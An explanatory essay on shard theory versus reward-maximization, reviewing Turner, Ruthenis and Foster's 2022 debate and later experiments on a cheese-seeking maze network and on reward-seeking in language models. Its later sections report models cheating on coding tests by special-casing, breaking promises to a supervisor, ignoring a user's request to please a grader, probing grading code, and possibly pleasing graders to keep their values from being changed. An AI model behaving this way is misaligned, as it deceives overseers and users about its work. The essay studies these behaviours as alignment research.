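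Shah admitted that the argument was loose. Perhaps trainers could instill good values after solving 80% of the deeper problem, but would have to solve more than 99% of it to build a safe grader. Foster conceded that the advantage of values wasn't obvious but found them more promising on balance.

Nobody in these exchanges showed that the two thresholds differ by that much, but Turner had a reason to think they differ. A grader has to be right about every plan the AI could ever imagine, while trainers have to give the right reward only in situations the AI actually encounters, and only until it is smart enough to steer its own training. Trainers therefore have far fewer cases to get right, although the mistakes with pictures and quartz can happen in those cases too.

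### Growing up

Even if training goes well, the AI may change as it becomes more capable. Turner had an imaginary Soares raise this worry by asking whether getting smarter just means considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answered that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to get "smart" in a way that leaves it deluded, and will turn down any upgrade it expects to have this effect. Shah was less confident about such foresight, and thought that if people could edit their own brains, several of them would not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves.

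Thane Ruthenis expected something more drastic than a careless upgrade. In his example, a pandemic closes value-child's school and he goes to live on a tropical island with his grandmother, who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. The ocean is just outside, and he can put off his recorded lectures forever. His hard-work shard formed around classrooms and friends who talk about video games, so little on the island activates it. He can still avoid wasting his first week by making hard work an explicit goal, running through the day in his head to see what will distract him, and thinking up new rules for dealing with it.

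Ruthenis took this to be how mature minds work in general. They observe their own shards, infer what the shards are for, and adopt the answer as an explicit value. An explicit value like "working hard" is a different sort of object from a shard, so an agent can maximize it even if maximizing a shard is a type error, as Turner had said. In time the agent will combine its explicit values into one utility function, and the result may surprise anyone who knew the shards. A kind person with separate shards for not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend may become a utilitarian who drops the rule against killing. An AI might likewise conclude that its concern for humans was part of some more abstract purpose that doesn't require humans. On this account, shard theory describes immature minds, which become wrapper-minds as they mature.

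Foster replied that value-child still depends on his shards, because circuits built by past reinforcement have to lead him to adopt the goal and keep it in mind when the cake arrives. Ruthenis gave the example of someone who accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. The person never pictures the night in detail, so the no-spiders shard doesn't activate until there is a spider on their nose. Someone with "avoid spiders" as an explicit value would have checked for them before accepting. Foster agreed that a habit of checking is useful, but said that without a shard that makes spiders unpleasant, the person would notice that the plan involves spiders and go ahead anyway.

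Foster and Ruthenis also disagreed about how much moral philosophy changes people's values. Foster doubted that many children who start out with "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon those values when they grow up and discover moral philosophy. Most adults, Foster thought, wear their ideology as "attire" and go on making decisions as before. Ruthenis answered that some people, such as effective altruists, do try to live by their abstract conclusions, and expected superintelligences to be better at it. Foster thought such people change less than Ruthenis believed.

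Much of this disagreement is about whether a mind contains a separate planner. Ruthenis thought that capable minds all develop a fairly simple general-purpose search (GPS), which can serve any goal but can use only knowledge that the mind has made explicit. Foster thought that planning is just what shards do when their outputs feed back in as inputs, much as a language model writes an essay by predicting one word after another. Ruthenis admitted being unsure how the system that works out what the shards want would arise. In the thread *I don’t think the GPS “searches over all relevant plans”*, Turner complained that Ruthenis's model seemed to include the kind of exhaustive search that the November essays had warned about. Ruthenis replied that the model had not originally included it and didn't depend on it.

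The island example shows convincingly that explicit goals are useful in new surroundings, but not that an agent will maximize them. Value-child needs to do enough work to pass his courses, and Ruthenis acknowledged that a planner might want its measure of hard work to be "above a certain number" rather than as high as possible. Foster also asked why an agent would risk converting its values into a formula when an AI could make exact copies of itself. Ruthenis thought that a superintelligence would find the conversion trivial and would have no reason to avoid it if being a wrapper-mind made it more effective.

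If Ruthenis is right, the slogan is only partly true. An adult value-child who maximizes hard work still wants hard work and doesn't want to fool himself about it. But he has inferred this goal from his own shards, and if he got it slightly wrong, he will now maximize the wrong thing. A single explicit goal doesn't have the tolerance for error that Turner had claimed for many small influences.

Ruthenis gave a second argument in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (28 December 2022), while accepting that shard theory describes a real stage in how agents form values. Methods such as natural selection and gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, correct an agent whenever it does badly, so they correct it less as it improves. Rules of thumb that work in one environment fail in another and need correcting again. If training is varied enough, the agents that need the least correction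 are those that represent the training objective itself and work out how to achieve it in each environment. Ruthenis therefore expected any sufficiently strong agent to represent the training objective.

This identifies a pressure but doesn't show how much effect it has. In discussion with Shah, Turner had raised a relevant point from Quintin Pope. Engineers can often get a small model to perform better by training it to imitate a larger one than by training it directly, so direct training evidently doesn't find the best settings the small model could have. Training that rewards an agent for pursuing its objective may likewise stop well short of producing an agent that pursues nothing else.

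Ruthenis's two arguments also lead to different predictions about the mature agent. In the island argument, the agent maximizes whatever its own shards were aiming at, which might be diamonds, quartz or hard work. In the December essay, it pursues what its training rewarded. If this second agent comes to represent its objective as the score itself, it is a grown-up evaluation-child, and Turner would be wrong about what training tends to produce. Researchers have since begun to look for this in trained models.

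## Evidence from trained systems, 2023 to 2026

Turner expected training to leave an agent with many influences on its behavior, each tied to the situations in which it formed, while Ruthenis expected strong agents to end up pursuing whatever their training rewarded. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments that bear on this disagreement, first on a tiny network and later on large language models.

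### A network that looked for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, studied a small neural network that another group had trained to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 cells. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

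The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and tried to predict from the layout which one the network would go to. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the choice after they controlled for the number of steps. For an agent that weighed cheese against the effort of reaching it, only the number of steps should matter, because it can't walk through walls. The straight-line effect seems more consistent with a shard that nearby cheese activates.

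The researchers then examined the network's internal values. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, called channels, and in 11 of them high values marked the position of the cheese. To check that the network used these channels, the team overwrote them with values from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 values at this stage often sent the network to a spot with no cheese. This edit worked less well far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other cheese-seeking circuits the team hadn't found.

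This is good evidence that training can produce context-dependent influences spread over many parts of a network. But the maze network only reacts to a picture and can't reflect on its own thinking. It also couldn't have learned about its reward from the mazes, so it had no chance to become an agent that pursues reward. The result also illustrates Shah's worry about training, since the trainers wanted a network that sought cheese and got one that partly sought a corner.

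Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. They compared more than 100 training sequences across more than 250 such environments and found that salient features helped drive the agents' behaviour.

### Good answers, bad habits

Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument because their training data discusses reward and they can reason about it. In 2025, researchers working with Turner had a model solve coding problems and discarded every solution that cheated by special-casing, which means writing code that passes the particular tests without solving the general problem. They trained the model only on the remaining solutions, but it cheated more afterwards. In many of those solutions, the model's written reasoning had discussed special-casing,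 and training reinforced that habit along with the honest answer.

Turner took the result as evidence that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. If training simply pushed a model towards whatever scored well, perfectly labelled examples should not have made it cheat more. Turner claimed to have suspected that models could learn to cheat under perfect feedback, and to have encouraged research on the question, but not to have predicted the exact result.

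Some readers thought Turner was claiming too much credit. One pointed out that earlier experiments had also produced bad behaviour from perfect labels. Another noted that the experiment concerns what a model writes before its answer, while Turner's original claim concerned the hidden computations behind that writing. Training makes the rewarded words more likely through whatever computation is easiest to reinforce, which may not be the one that first produced them. The experiment also can't show whether a model learned to want reward, because training never rewarded cheating.

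Turner later ranked the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" as the most important of Turner's 2022 posts, but wished it had stated its main lessons more plainly. Turner complained that prominent researchers still assumed that trained agents would maximize reward, and described challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, about this after a talk. A reader suspected that Bengio was describing what training searches for, while Turner was describing what the trained policy aims at. Turner answered that Bengio had been talking about the trained policies.

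Turner had become less attached to the essay's accompanying advice, which was to think about which shards will form and make sure they don't care about bad things such as reward. Turner no longer expected the networks themselves to be agents, and thought the most influential AIs would be language models used as tools inside larger software. Companies have since trained their language models with far more reinforcement learning, including on tasks where the model acts as an agent, so the advice may matter more than Turner then thought.

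A critic on LessWrong called the essay harmful and argued that its claim applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of learning agents. The critic said that people and today's language models do optimize reward, which is why models such as Anthropic's Claude cheat on their tasks. Another reader replied that either type of training algorithm can produce agents that pursue reward and agents that don't. Cheating also doesn't prove that a model pursues reward. A model may special-case tests because training rewarded that kind of code, without considering who is grading it. One way to tell whether a model is pursuing reward or repeating a habit is to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

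### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

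The researchers began by describing fictional worlds in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite. They used a language model to expand each description into thousands of fake memos, articles and blog posts, then trained a copy of the model under study on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognized that it was being tested.

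The two parties have to want opposite things, because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In early trials, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. With opposed preferences, the measure for a style f is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f),

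where R is how often the model uses f. The researchers convert both rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that changes near 0% or 100% don't look artificially small. As a check, they trained three models to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure picked out the right party for each.

They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a reinforcement learning run that made OpenAI's o3 more capable and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. The checkpoints' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and EU law. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from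 the documents.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and had to break it to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards completion | Broke it when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped this. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint. The researchers suspect this was because the documents drew attention to honesty.

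These checkpoints resemble evaluation-child, who acts like value-child as long as high ratings require hard work. A reward-seeking model likewise behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, until the grader rewards something they don't intend. In one transcript that the researchers selected, a user asks for an odd number, but the model notices that a grader rewards even ones and disregards the user's request.

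Some models also investigate the grader, as evaluation-child did before he found the runes. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints looked for or opened the grading code in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by the testing group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. It is no longer safe to assume that models like these don't learn to pursue reward in training.

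But the o3 results don't show that the checkpoints want high scores for their own sake. An AI that wants something else may please its grader to keep training from changing its values, and the measure can't distinguish the two motives. Reward-seeking also need not dominate everything a model does. Højmark and colleagues expect it to vary with context, so that a model might think about graders when it writes code and hardly at all in ordinary conversation. That would fit a shard for pleasing graders that coding tasks both built and activate. Højmark and colleagues also report an Anthropic finding similar to the cheese-channel result. Steering against the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

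The study also doesn't test whether value-child would be safe. Its alternative to the grader's preference is always someone else's preference, whereas value-child cares about the work itself. A model that sides with users might care about their projects, or it might want their approval, in which case it is evaluation-child with a different judge. To test Turner's hope, researchers would need to observe a model known to value something like honesty itself as it became more capable.

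The trend in o3 may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project on another model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

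### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait tends to spread during reinforcement learning if attempts that show it earn more reward than attempts that don't. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 of every 100 attempts, and succeeds in 8 of those 10 and 45 of the other 90. If training made attempts more common in proportion to their success, the share that involve thinking about the grader would rise from 10% to 8/(8 + 45), or about 15%, after one round. Biologists describe such changes in a population with the Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning. In a simple simulated policy, traits became more common if they accompanied good actions and rarer if they accompanied bad ones.

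This doesn't explain why thinking about the grader would beat being good at the task. *Physics of RL*, a post, presents a mathematical toy model in which an AI either reasons about reward or uses a task-specific skill on each attempt, and improves faster at whichever approach it uses more. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win if it starts out more effective and the skill is slow to catch up, or if it starts out equally effective but improves much faster.

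When a model trains on many tasks, what it learns on one can transfer to others. If reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills do, it becomes dominant once the tasks are varied enough. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They confirmed the framework in experiments on several training pipelines and models, and argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

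*Physics of RL* relies on the idea that varied training penalizes tricks that work in only one place. Ruthenis's 2022 argument from varied training uses a similar idea, but *Physics of RL* doesn't discuss it. Its conclusion is much weaker than a prediction of wrapper-minds, because its toy model predicts only how often a model will reason about reward, and the model may care about other things too.

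Its author called several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is also thinking about its reward. A commenter suggested that drives specific to one kind of task might be easier to learn because they bring the best strategies to mind. Another noted that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, though it has nothing to do with reward-seeking, so varied training might strengthen honest general skills instead of reward-seeking. Which effect is larger will depend on quantities that the author proposes to measure first in small, purpose-built models.

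We could not tell which AIs are safe even from a precise forecast of reward-seeking. A commenter on the post imagined a health AI whose training rewards it according to the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The AI might come to pursue those measurements and force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, without ever thinking about its reward. The post's author agreed that the model doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad, and added that a reward-seeker might behave perfectly well if it asked itself what a good grader would reward when no grader was present.
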